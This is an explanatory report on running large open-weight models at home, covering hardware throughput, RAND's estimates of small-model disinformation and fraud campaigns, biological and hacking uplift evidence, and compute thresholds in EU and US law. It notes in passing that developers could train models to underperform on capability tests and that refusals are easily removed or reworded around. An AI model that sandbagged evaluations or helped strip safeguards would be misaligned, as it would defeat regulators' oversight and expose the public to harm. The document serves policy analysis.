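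In November 2026, Apple researchers ran Meta's 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open on four M5 Ultras. KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026), from a Korean site about Apple products, reports 36.73 tokens per second with 8,192 tokens of text. Apple advertises that a cluster of four runs up to three times as fast as a single machine.

Four 512 GB M5 Ultras would cost at least $89,000, and their 2 TB of memory could hold Kimi K3 at its original precision. Generating each token requires reading about 58 GB of weights, so the combined bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second allows a maximum of 82 tokens per second. Geerling's cluster reached about a sixth of its maximum. At the same fraction, Kimi K3 would generate about 14 tokens per second, which is fast enough for a conversation. One buyer could run one of the largest open-weight models at home, and whether a limit on hardware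 would cover the cluster depends on how the limit measures capacity.

### What a model of this size can do

GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Claude Opus 5 led that month with 63, and Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on one gaming card, scored 52. SemiAnalysis puts Kimi K3 level with GLM-5.3, although Kimi K3's other score that month was 57. On this index, the owner of a single desktop loses little by being unable to run Kimi K3. These scores predate the autumn, when Artificial Analysis made the index harder.

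In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged both models capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay closed-model companies for. Kimi K3 may even have outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the researchers' own set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because the software around it was better.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as coding and using tools. On the company's own tests, the gains over two months were large:

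| Test | What it covers | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Hard command-line tasks | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Long software-engineering tasks | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming flaws in source code | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 |

Hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai had expected. A desktop owner could get the better model by downloading a new file, since the two models need about the same memory at the same precision.

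According to the two companies' own figures, the laptop model Edge0-145B scores nearly as high as GLM-5.3, with 64.6 versus 66.9 on DeepSWE and 86.5 versus 88.2 on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1. If outside tests confirm those results, the expensive desktop has little advantage in ordinary programming. Terminal-Bench 3.0 might distinguish the two models better, because GLM-5.2 did well on the older version but almost completely failed the newer one.

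In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes to write working exploits, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. When someone runs such a model at home, no provider can refuse their requests or suspend their account.

As with the laptop's models, most of these scores probably come from higher-precision versions, and a 4-bit copy's scores may drop more on long agentic tasks than on short questions.

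### One desktop and one server

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, measures the throughput of data-centre chips on requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Its *Fastest GPU for GLM-5* reports that NVIDIA's B300 chip processes 2,988 tokens per second while each user receives 50 tokens per second. *Running GLM-5 on MI355X* puts the figure for AMD's MI355X at 967. Both figures include input tokens, so only about a ninth of the tokens are new text.

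*eight B300 chips: 2,988 × 8 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 2.7 requests per second ≈ 230,000 per day*

In the oMLX measurements with 8,000 tokens of text, the M3 Ultra read 155.6 tokens per second and wrote 13.7. The M5 Ultra should write about 1.47 times as fast, in proportion to its memory bandwidth, and, according to Apple's figures, read up to four times as fast.

*reading: 8,000 ÷ (155.6 × 4) ≈ 13 seconds*

*writing: 1,000 ÷ (13.7 × 1.47) ≈ 50 seconds*

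*requests per day: 86,400 ÷ 63 ≈ 1,400*

Batching raises the desktop's output too. In the oMLX test, total writing speed rose from 17.1 tokens per second with one request to 44.1 with eight. The gain was less than eightfold partly because GLM-5 is a mixture of experts. If the router picks 8 of 256 experts at random for each token, eight requests use about 57 different experts per layer, seven times as many as one request. If the new desktop gains as much from batching, it can complete about 2,700 requests a day. Caches for eight texts of this length would take up about 55 GB, which fits beside the smaller GLM-5.2 file but not beside Unsloth's 467 GB version of GLM-5.3.

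| Machine | Requests per day | Tokens written per day |
|---|---|---|
| M5 Ultra desktop, one request at a time (estimate) | 1,400 | 1.4 million |
| M5 Ultra desktop, eight at a time (estimate) | 2,700 | 2.7 million |
| Server with eight MI355X chips | 74,000 | 74 million |
| Server with eight B300 chips | 230,000 | 230 million |

One B300 server does as much of this work as roughly 85 to 170 desktops. SemiAnalysis' newer *Fastest GPU for GLM-5.3* gives much higher speeds for coding agents, 17,282 tokens per second for each B300 and 52,305 for each chip in a GB300 rack. At that speed, the whole 72-chip rack processes about 325 billion tokens a day. But most of these tokens are ones the agents reread, so the totals are a poor measure of how much new text the chips produce.

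The difference in cost per token is much smaller than the difference in output. If the desktop lasts three years and runs day and night, it costs about $21 a day including electricity. Handling eight requests at a time, it processes 24 million tokens a day, including input, at about 90 cents per million. SemiAnalysis gives 43 cents for the MI355X at the prices of large cloud companies. Someone who uses the desktop to avoid provider logs would therefore pay roughly twice as much per token if it is always busy.

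### Tasks for one copy and tasks for thousands

On Z.ai's private coding test, GLM-5.3 writes about 75,000 tokens per task at its highest effort setting and succeeds on 34.5 per cent of tasks. If it reads and writes in the same proportion as in the SemiAnalysis test, the desktop could attempt 19 to 36 such tasks a day, and the B300 server about 3,000. Writing one program, searching one company's documents or advising one person through a long project needs only one copy of the model. An attack on one target can also need only one copy, if the model is good enough to carry it out. Extra copies help less when each step depends on the one before, so the server can finish such work sooner mainly because it writes faster for each user, at 50 tokens per second or more instead of about 20.

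Other work is large because it consists of many separate jobs. Z.ai and Chinese security teams used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Someone checking that many projects, serving a million users or generating practice material to train another model needs to run many copies of the model at once. A thousand copies, each writing 50 tokens per second, would need about 19 of the B300 servers.

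Repeated attempts can partly make up for a weaker model, as long as a computer can check the result cheaply, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the 36 attempts the desktop can make in a day give an 84 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the chance per attempt is one in a thousand, 36 attempts give less than 4 per cent, while 3,000 attempts on the server give 95 per cent. The desktop would need almost three months to make 3,000 attempts. Both machines would do worse than the formula predicts, because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. Running more copies does not help with a problem the model cannot solve at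 all.

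## A simulation of harmful campaigns on consumer hardware

A few copies of a small AI model can write a few million words of misleading text. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the American research organization RAND, estimated how much computation a small model would need to produce the material for some well-known cases of disinformation, fraud and impersonation. Puri counts a model as small if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is about what fits on a good gaming graphics card. Puri concludes that limits on computation cannot stop such campaigns without also stopping a lot of ordinary work.

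### How fast models are shrinking

Puri first measured how quickly the model size needed for a given score is falling, using a public Hugging Face leaderboard. It had results for over 5,000 open models on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions. Puri averaged each model's six scores. For each date, Puri then took all the models above a given average and found the size that separates the smallest quarter from the rest. For models averaging above 35 per cent, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

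The paper appeared in January 2026, but Puri consulted its web sources in May 2025, so the year in question probably ended around then. All the models are now old, and the best of them averaged only 52 per cent. The method also depends on what people upload. Hobbyists publish many variants of popular small models, and a surge in these uploads lowers the figure even if the smallest capable model stays the same size.

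A newer comparison at a higher score gives a slower rate. Qwen 2.5 72B, the best laptop model of September 2024, scored 71 on MMLU-Pro, one of the six benchmarks. *BIRDS* (2026), a study of how running language models affects biodiversity, gives 69.4 for Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone and came out 19 months later. Comparing their file sizes at 4 bits gives:

*40 GB ÷ 4.8 GB ≈ 8 times smaller in 19 months, or about 4 times per year*

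A still smaller model may have reached that score, so the true rate could be higher.

### What the campaigns would need

Puri used four historical cases to set the scale of the simulated campaigns. One was an email fraud that cost the network company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015, and another was a network of automated Twitter accounts active around the Brexit referendum. The other two were DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images of real people, and telephone fraud with cloned voices.

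Puri expressed each case as an amount of output. The Twitter network required 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written within 15 to 30 days. The email fraud required 2,500 to 25,000 messages, and the app about 100,000 images. For the voice fraud, speed matters more than volume, because a caller expects an answer within a second or two.

Puri measured the arithmetic and memory traffic needed to generate one post, image or second of speech by running popular open models on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Puri then used a Monte Carlo simulation to account for uncertainty. In each trial, the program drew random values for the number of posts, their length, the deadline and the size of the model, and added up the computing resources required. Puri took the range that contained 95 per cent of the trials and widened it tenfold in both directions. The higher ceiling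 allows for reasoning and background research, and the lower floor for more efficient software.

One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, can handle most of the resulting ranges. Neither chip was under American export controls. Ten V100s, which Puri expected to cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, exceeded every upper estimate.

The text cases are easy to check with the formula for arithmetic per token. For the Twitter network, before the tenfold widening, it gives:

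*lowest: 2 × 2 billion parameters × 2.5 million tokens = 10¹⁶ operations*

*highest: 2 × 30 billion parameters × 10 million tokens = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations*

An RTX 5090 running Qwen3.8 27B at 60 to 80 tokens per second would generate 10 million tokens in less than two days. Even an iPhone running Bonsai 27B at 5 tokens per second could generate roughly 2.5 million tokens in six days.

Puri compared the campaigns with each chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, but not with its memory capacity. At 16 bits, the precision used in the tests, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB, and a V100 has at most 32 GB. Quantization solves this, since the same model needs about 17 GB at 4 bits. It also helps with the voice fraud, where the model may have to write 30 tokens in one second:

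*at 16 bits: 60 GB × 30 tokens per second = 1,800 GB/s*

*at 4 bits: 17 GB × 30 tokens per second ≈ 510 GB/s*

The V100 reads about 900 GB per second from memory, so it runs the larger models too slowly at 16 bits but fast enough at 4 bits.

### Why a lower limit would hit ordinary work

All the models in the simulation fall below the European threshold on training compute. A government could respond by setting its limits much lower, so Puri also estimated how much computation five ordinary jobs use. The first two rows of the table come from the formula above, without the tenfold widening, and the rest are Puri's estimates.

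| Work | Trillion operations |
|---|---|
| Twitter network | 10,000–600,000 |
| Email fraud, text only | 1,000–750,000 |
| Transcribing one day of calls in a 20-person call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening one day of email for 1,000 employees | 100–1,000 |
| Recognizing objects from one car's cameras for 4 hours | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1,000,000 |
| Training one advertising recommendation model | 1,000,000–10,000,000 |

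Puri's claim that each of the ordinary jobs needs more computation than any of the campaigns is too strong. Only the recommendation model's range is entirely above those of the two text campaigns, and the call centre and the email filter are at or below the bottom of those campaigns' ranges.

Some of this is due to errors in the estimates. Puri assumes that 1,000 employees each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens a day, which makes 10 million tokens, but the paper gives the total as 800,000. With the right total, a day of email screening takes about 10,000 trillion operations, as many as in the low estimate for the Twitter network. The call-centre figure also looks too low. It allows fewer than 200 million operations per second of speech, whereas even the smallest version of Whisper, the speech-recognition model Puri used, needs roughly a billion.

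The policy argument still holds after these corrections because it requires only that the two kinds of work overlap, as Puri says in the introduction. At its theoretical top speed at 4-bit precision, one RTX 5090 can do 600,000 trillion operations, the high estimate for the Twitter network, in about six minutes. A limit strict enough to prevent the campaign would therefore also stop almost anyone who uses a gaming card for anything besides games. Businesses and researchers would reach the limit first, because a company screens its email every day, while a campaign needs its computation only once.

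Puri uses the protein study to illustrate the overlap, saying its computation could supposedly generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. That figure seems to count each token as a piece. At the top of the range, a model with 2 billion parameters could write 250 million tokens, or about 2.5 million posts of 100 tokens. That is still about 25 times the largest version of the Twitter network.

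Puri accepts that limits on computation would restrict the scale of harms that grow with it, such as mass surveillance or swarms of autonomous drones. But the Twitter network was already small, so a tighter limit on size would not have affected it.

### From content to harm

The simulation shows what it costs to produce the material, but that matters little if the material doesn't convince anyone. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough, and relies on other researchers' experiments. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages that were about as persuasive as those from many larger models. In others, people recognized fake faces and synthetic voices from much smaller models only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

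The evidence on fraudulent email is more indirect. Puri cites an experiment that used Claude 3.5, a closed model, and infers that small open models can match it because some of them rank higher when users vote on which answers they prefer. Users may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Still, models that run on a single gaming card have improved so much since then that writing quality is unlikely to be the obstacle.

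Other obstacles remain. The simulated email fraud assumes that the attacker already controls corporate email accounts, and the Twitter network had 13,000 accounts to post from. Both campaigns took place before language models could write usable text, so neither needed AI. A model would save labour. At one minute per post, one person would need more than 1,000 hours to write the network's 65,000 posts. It is uncertain whether the posts changed any votes, and Puri says only that the network is "thought to have influenced" the result.

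Crime statistics don't show how much small models contribute to crime. Puri cites $2.9 billion in American losses from business email fraud in 2023, but reports of such crimes rarely name the model used. DeepNude is the clearest case of a small model causing harm. Users downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies still circulate.

### Biological weapons

Puri mentions in passing that someone designing a pathogen might also need very little computation, but does not simulate this. The arithmetic is plausible, since a million tokens of advice from a model with 30 billion parameters take 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, well within the range for the Twitter network. It is harder to establish whether the advice would be any good.

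One of the models tested since then is Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model for agents on the user's own hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta shrank it to less than 20 GB.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a model that fits on a gaming card with twelve larger open-weight models. On 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the thirteen models scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent, and 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert. On a test of molecular biology, the lowest score was 43.2 per cent, and 33 per cent is enough to beat the median expert. The smallest model therefore beats the median expert on both tests, and models many times its size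 do only moderately better.

Answering test questions is much easier than guiding a beginner through a project. Reflection AI also gave 20 people without scientific training five hours each to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The exercise was hypothetical and involved no laboratory work. Ten people used Beam, the company's own model with 501 billion parameters, and ten used Kimi K3, which is larger. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 per cent of the Kimi K3 group's combined score.

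The company concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too confident for a trial with ten people per model, one of whom did far better than the rest. The trial also had no group using only a search engine, so it can't show how much the models helped. But it gives no reason to expect more help from a 30-billion-parameter model than from these two.

Other evidence is mixed. SecureBio and RAND analysed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study and found that language models often gave novices wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites controlled studies and new benchmarks in which AI systems gave substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though it calls for larger studies to confirm this.

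Muse Glimmer refused 77 per cent of high-risk biology requests, more than any other model in Reflection AI's comparison. Ten of the thirteen models refused 36 per cent or fewer. But refusals offer little protection once someone has a model's weights. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes removing the safeguards from open-weight models as trivial and cheap. Guerra also calls getting information from a model "one small step" towards an attack, since an attacker would still need materials, a working agent and a way to release it.

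The developers of a medium-sized open model tested versions of it with the refusals removed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the weapon instructions these versions gave were incomplete and added nothing to what is on the web. The test left out biological and nuclear weapons on the grounds that nobody could make them at home.

Chatbots are not the only AI models that could help an attacker and fit on a home computer. Specialized biological tools include models that design proteins, and many have far fewer parameters than a chatbot. Pharmaceutical and biotech companies already restrict access to many of their own tools and data. Guerra finds open-source biological tools and data more worrying than these proprietary ones, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological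 tools and a closer assessment of 57 leading ones. Of those that the assessors classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open source. The numbers are small, since the *International AI Safety Report* puts the dangerous share at 23 per cent:

*57 tools × 23 per cent ≈ 13, and 13 × 61.5 per cent ≈ 8*

Using such tools normally takes expertise. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that language-model agents can take the first steps in using them, which could let more people use them.

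### Serious hacking

In hacking, small models have so far done better at finding flaws than at carrying out attacks. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a 32-billion-parameter programming model that solved 10 of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each. The model did not fully compromise any of ten practice machines, even though Meta told it which kinds of vulnerability to look for and gave it the result of any step it failed. The much larger gpt-oss-120B did about equally well.

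These results probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do with a small model now. The comparison models date from 2025, and Meta did not retrain its model for attacks. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes such retraining for gpt-oss, which still scored below the company's closed o3 model on tests of dangerous abilities. But by February 2026, an ordinary 35-billion-parameter Qwen model roughly matched o3 on Epoch AI's general index, so scoring below o3 is less reassuring than it was.

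The security company AISLE tested small models on flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models tested recognized one serious flaw when shown the right piece of code. Three of the eight had between 20 and 32 billion parameters, and none of those three fully explained a subtler flaw. When shown the repaired version of the first piece of code, the 20-billion-parameter model still reported a flaw in all three runs, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in one run of three.

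Picking out the right code is a large part of the work. In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, AISLE used a simple program to pass entire codebases to small models, and found the first flaw again, along with new ones that the software's maintainers confirmed. AISLE sells a system that works with many models, so it has an interest in showing that the model matters less than the system. Fort acknowledges that the first tests don't show open models finding and exploiting a flaw on their own.

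GLM-5.3 can write working exploits, but it and the open-weight models AISI tested on simulated networks are too large for a gaming graphics card. The evidence on serious attacks therefore supports only half of Puri's argument. A limit on computation would be no better at stopping such attacks, since a single long attack needs only one copy of a model, but the models that come closest to carrying one out have well over 30 billion parameters.

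### What Puri proposes instead

Puri's first proposal is to judge models by what they can do. A regulator would test them for abilities such as deception and persuasion, and would review or restrict models that score too high. This requires an expert body to keep the tests up to date, and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. Current practice falls far short of this proposal. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of its recommended evaluation approaches, while most met none.

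Defenders can also use AI, for example to detect cloned voices or repair software. Puri expects this to work better against fraud and hacking than against pathogens, because designing a pathogen could be much easier than making a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population. Many firms lack the staff and money for such defences.

Developers could build filters into the models themselves, along with watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. But a script for a fraudulent phone call can look much like a sales script, and users can often get around a filter by rewording their request. On a home computer, the owner may be able to remove the filter.

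The remaining proposal is to make society harder to harm, through media education, incident reporting and controls on the materials an attack requires. Puri warns that this needs money and cooperation between many sectors, and that the critical materials are difficult to identify. In biology, synthetic DNA is already clearly one of them, and the United States introduced new rules on ordering it in autumn 2026. The rules apply wherever the buyer got advice, including from an AI model in a data centre, one running on a gaming card, or a textbook.

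## Thresholds on training compute in law

Laws that set compute thresholds apply them to training a model, not to running one. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The thresholds determine which developers have to assess their models, publish safety plans or report incidents. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home has no duties under any of these laws.

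### The rules and their figures

The EU's AI Act has a special class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Under the text in force on July 27, 2026, shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

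The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a second, lower figure, not given in the Act, to help decide which models count as general-purpose. It is 10²³ operations, for models that generate text or speech or turn text into images or video. The figure is only an indication. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations isn't general-purpose, because it does only one thing. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

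These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing safety information from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

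California's threshold is ten times higher. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of frontier models must publish a basic report on each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments.

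New York copied California's definition word for word in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* but shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The 10²⁶ threshold first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it to the federal government. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bring back the 10²⁶ threshold and could override some state duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

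| Rule | Threshold in operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | above 10²³, as an indication | In force |
| EU, systemic risk | above 10²⁵, as a presumption | In force |
| California, SB 53 | above 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | above 10²⁶ | From January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | above 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |

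New York comes closest to regulating the running of models. A large developer may not "operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But only companies that trained a frontier model themselves and earn more than $500 million a year must file, so someone running downloaded weights doesn't have to.

### Device-sized models against the European threshold

Developers of open-weight models often publish how many tokens they trained on, so anyone can estimate the training compute. They have done so for three models relevant to the larger edge devices. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, a dense model from 2025 that fits on an RTX 5090, on 36 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2024 with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Z.ai trained GLM-5, the February 2026 model that a user timed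 on a 512 GB Mac Studio, on 28.5 trillion tokens.

At 6 operations per active parameter for each token, their training compute is:

*Qwen3-32B: 6 × 32.8 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴*

*DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴*

*GLM-5: 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴*

All three are below 10²⁵ and far below the American threshold of 10²⁶. The figures cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

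GLM-5 needs over twenty times as much memory as Qwen3-32B, yet its pre-training took slightly less computation. The contrast is greater with Llama 3.1 405B, an older dense model that Meta released in July 2024 and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | File at 4.5 bits | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 33 billion | 33 billion | 18 GB | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
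| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 377 GB | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 419 GB | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 228 GB | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Only the Llama model is above the European threshold, although its file is just over half the size of GLM-5's and it is much weaker. Both models fit on the desktop. The Llama model took more computation to train because it has ten times as many active parameters.

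Turning the formula around gives the number of tokens at which a model would cross the threshold:

*tokens needed = 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × active parameters)*

*3 billion active parameters: about 560 trillion tokens*

*27 billion: about 62 trillion*

*40 billion: about 42 trillion*

*104 billion (Kimi K3): about 16 trillion*

To cross the threshold by pre-training alone, a phone-sized model would need about fifteen times as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3, so no developer is likely to do it. A 27-billion-parameter model for a gaming card would need less than twice as much text as Qwen3, which is conceivable. Kimi K3 probably crossed the threshold, since it needed only 16 trillion tokens to do so, a modest amount for a large model in 2026. But it is too large to fit in a single desktop's memory.

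The lower European threshold, 10²³, covers far smaller models. The European Commission gives eight unnamed examples with about a billion parameters. One with 600 million parameters exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A larger one, with 3.8 billion parameters, stays below it at 7.5 × 10²² because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

### Which method to count with

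The Commission's guidelines give a formula that multiplies by total parameters, but only for dense models. Their general rule is to count the operations performed in each pass, which for a mixture of experts means using the active parameters. Applying the dense-model formula to DeepSeek-V3 with its total parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

Developers can also work from the hardware they used, multiplying the number of chips by the time, the peak speed and the share of that speed in use. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same arithmetic speed as an H100 at 16 bits. With the 50 per cent utilization that the Commission assumes in its examples, the result is about 50 per cent higher than the formula's:

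*2.79 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 5.0 × 10²⁴*

The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes to be within 30 per cent. The disagreement over DeepSeek-V3 does not matter because both results are below 10²⁵, but a similar disagreement could matter near a threshold. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which it converts into 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Those details match Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. For that model, the formula gives only about 7 × 10²², which is below the threshold for a general-purpose model. The chips were probably running at well under half their peak speed. A company that keeps good records can work out the correct figure, but an outsider who knows only the chip-hours could be wrong by a factor of ten.

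### Distillation and reinforcement learning

The European Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a large model from the training compute of a smaller model distilled from it. They include the compute used to generate the smaller model's training data, if the data are not publicly accessible, and the compute used to generate any answers that the developer discards.

Suppose a teacher model with 40 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a student model with 27 billion parameters on the best 1 trillion. Generating text takes 2 operations per active parameter per token, and training takes 6.

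*generating the data: 2 × 40 billion × 10 trillion = 8 × 10²³*

*training the student on it: 6 × 27 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²³*

*training the teacher, if it is GLM-5: 6.8 × 10²⁴, not counted*

Generation is the larger item because of the discarded answers. It would not count if the data came from a public collection, because the Commission excludes synthetic data that anyone can access, on the grounds that developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer who buys the answers from a closed-model company would have to guess how many active parameters the model has, since such companies rarely disclose this.

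Generation counts only towards the 10²⁵ threshold. For the lower one, the Commission includes just the computation that directly changes the model's parameters.

The first version of the RAISE Act from New York's legislature also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distilled model's own computation cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. DeepSeek priced the chip-hours for V3 at $2 each, or $5.6 million in total. At that price, the clause would have applied only to distilled models that took nearly as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, or more. The version that Governor Hochul signed dropped the clause, and California's law never had one.

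Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty, because it can go on long after the first training run. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model writes the attempts itself, so each token costs about 8 operations per active parameter, for writing and learning together. GLM-5's pre-training leaves room for about 3.2 × 10²⁴ further operations below the European threshold:

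*3.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 40 billion) ≈ 10 trillion tokens*

At 75,000 tokens per attempt, about what GLM-5.3 writes for a hard coding task, that comes to some 130 million attempts. This would be a very large reinforcement learning programme, but a conceivable one. Training the model that grades the attempts doesn't count.

The Commission counts all the compute a developer uses on a model after pre-training toward that model's total. The developer must track the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. California and New York also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. However, earlier versions of a model may already be on thousands of home computers by the time it crosses a threshold.

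### Models that someone else has modified

The guidelines have a separate rule for people who modify a model they didn't develop, as often happens with open-weight models. They normally take on the duties of a provider, the legal term for a company that puts a model on the market, only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as went into the original. If the model stays the same size, that means training it on more than a third as many tokens.

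Few modifications come near this. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 answers from its reasoning model R1, which greatly improved their mathematics. One was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens. Even assuming 10,000 tokens per answer and three passes over the data, the fine-tuning took a tiny fraction of the amount in the rule:

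*original: 6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴, and a third of it ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴*

*fine-tuning: 6 × 32.5 billion × 24 billion ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹*

DeepSeek could have done 250 times as much fine-tuning before reaching the limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will stay below the limit, and presents this as support for innovation. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than modifying a model for a company's customers, so the rule also excludes the riskiest changes.

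The one-third threshold is only an indication. The Commission's underlying test is whether a change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A lawyer could argue that removing a strong model's safeguards meets that test, however little computation it takes. The guidelines don't discuss this case.

American state law is less exact about modified models. California's definition of a frontier model counts the compute used in the original training run plus any compute a developer uses to modify "a preceding foundation model", so a modified copy of a frontier model might also be a frontier model. But a person becomes a frontier developer only by using, or intending to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, which rules out anyone working at home.

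### What the open-source exemption covers

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some duties that apply to general-purpose models. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model, and a developer outside the EU doesn't need a representative there. They still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

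For the exemption to apply, the European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone access, use, change and redistribute the model without payment. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's design and use. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A licence may include proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses.

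The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, a limit Arab48 also stresses. Their developers have the full set of duties even if the weights are free. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies only to this higher class, so developers of closed models below it don't have that duty either. The exemption therefore doesn't explain the lack of safety testing on device-sized models. If GLM-5's total training compute stays under 10²⁵ FLOP, Z.ai's main obligations under this part of the Act concern copyright and training data, not whether the model can break into computers.

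### The dispute over thresholds

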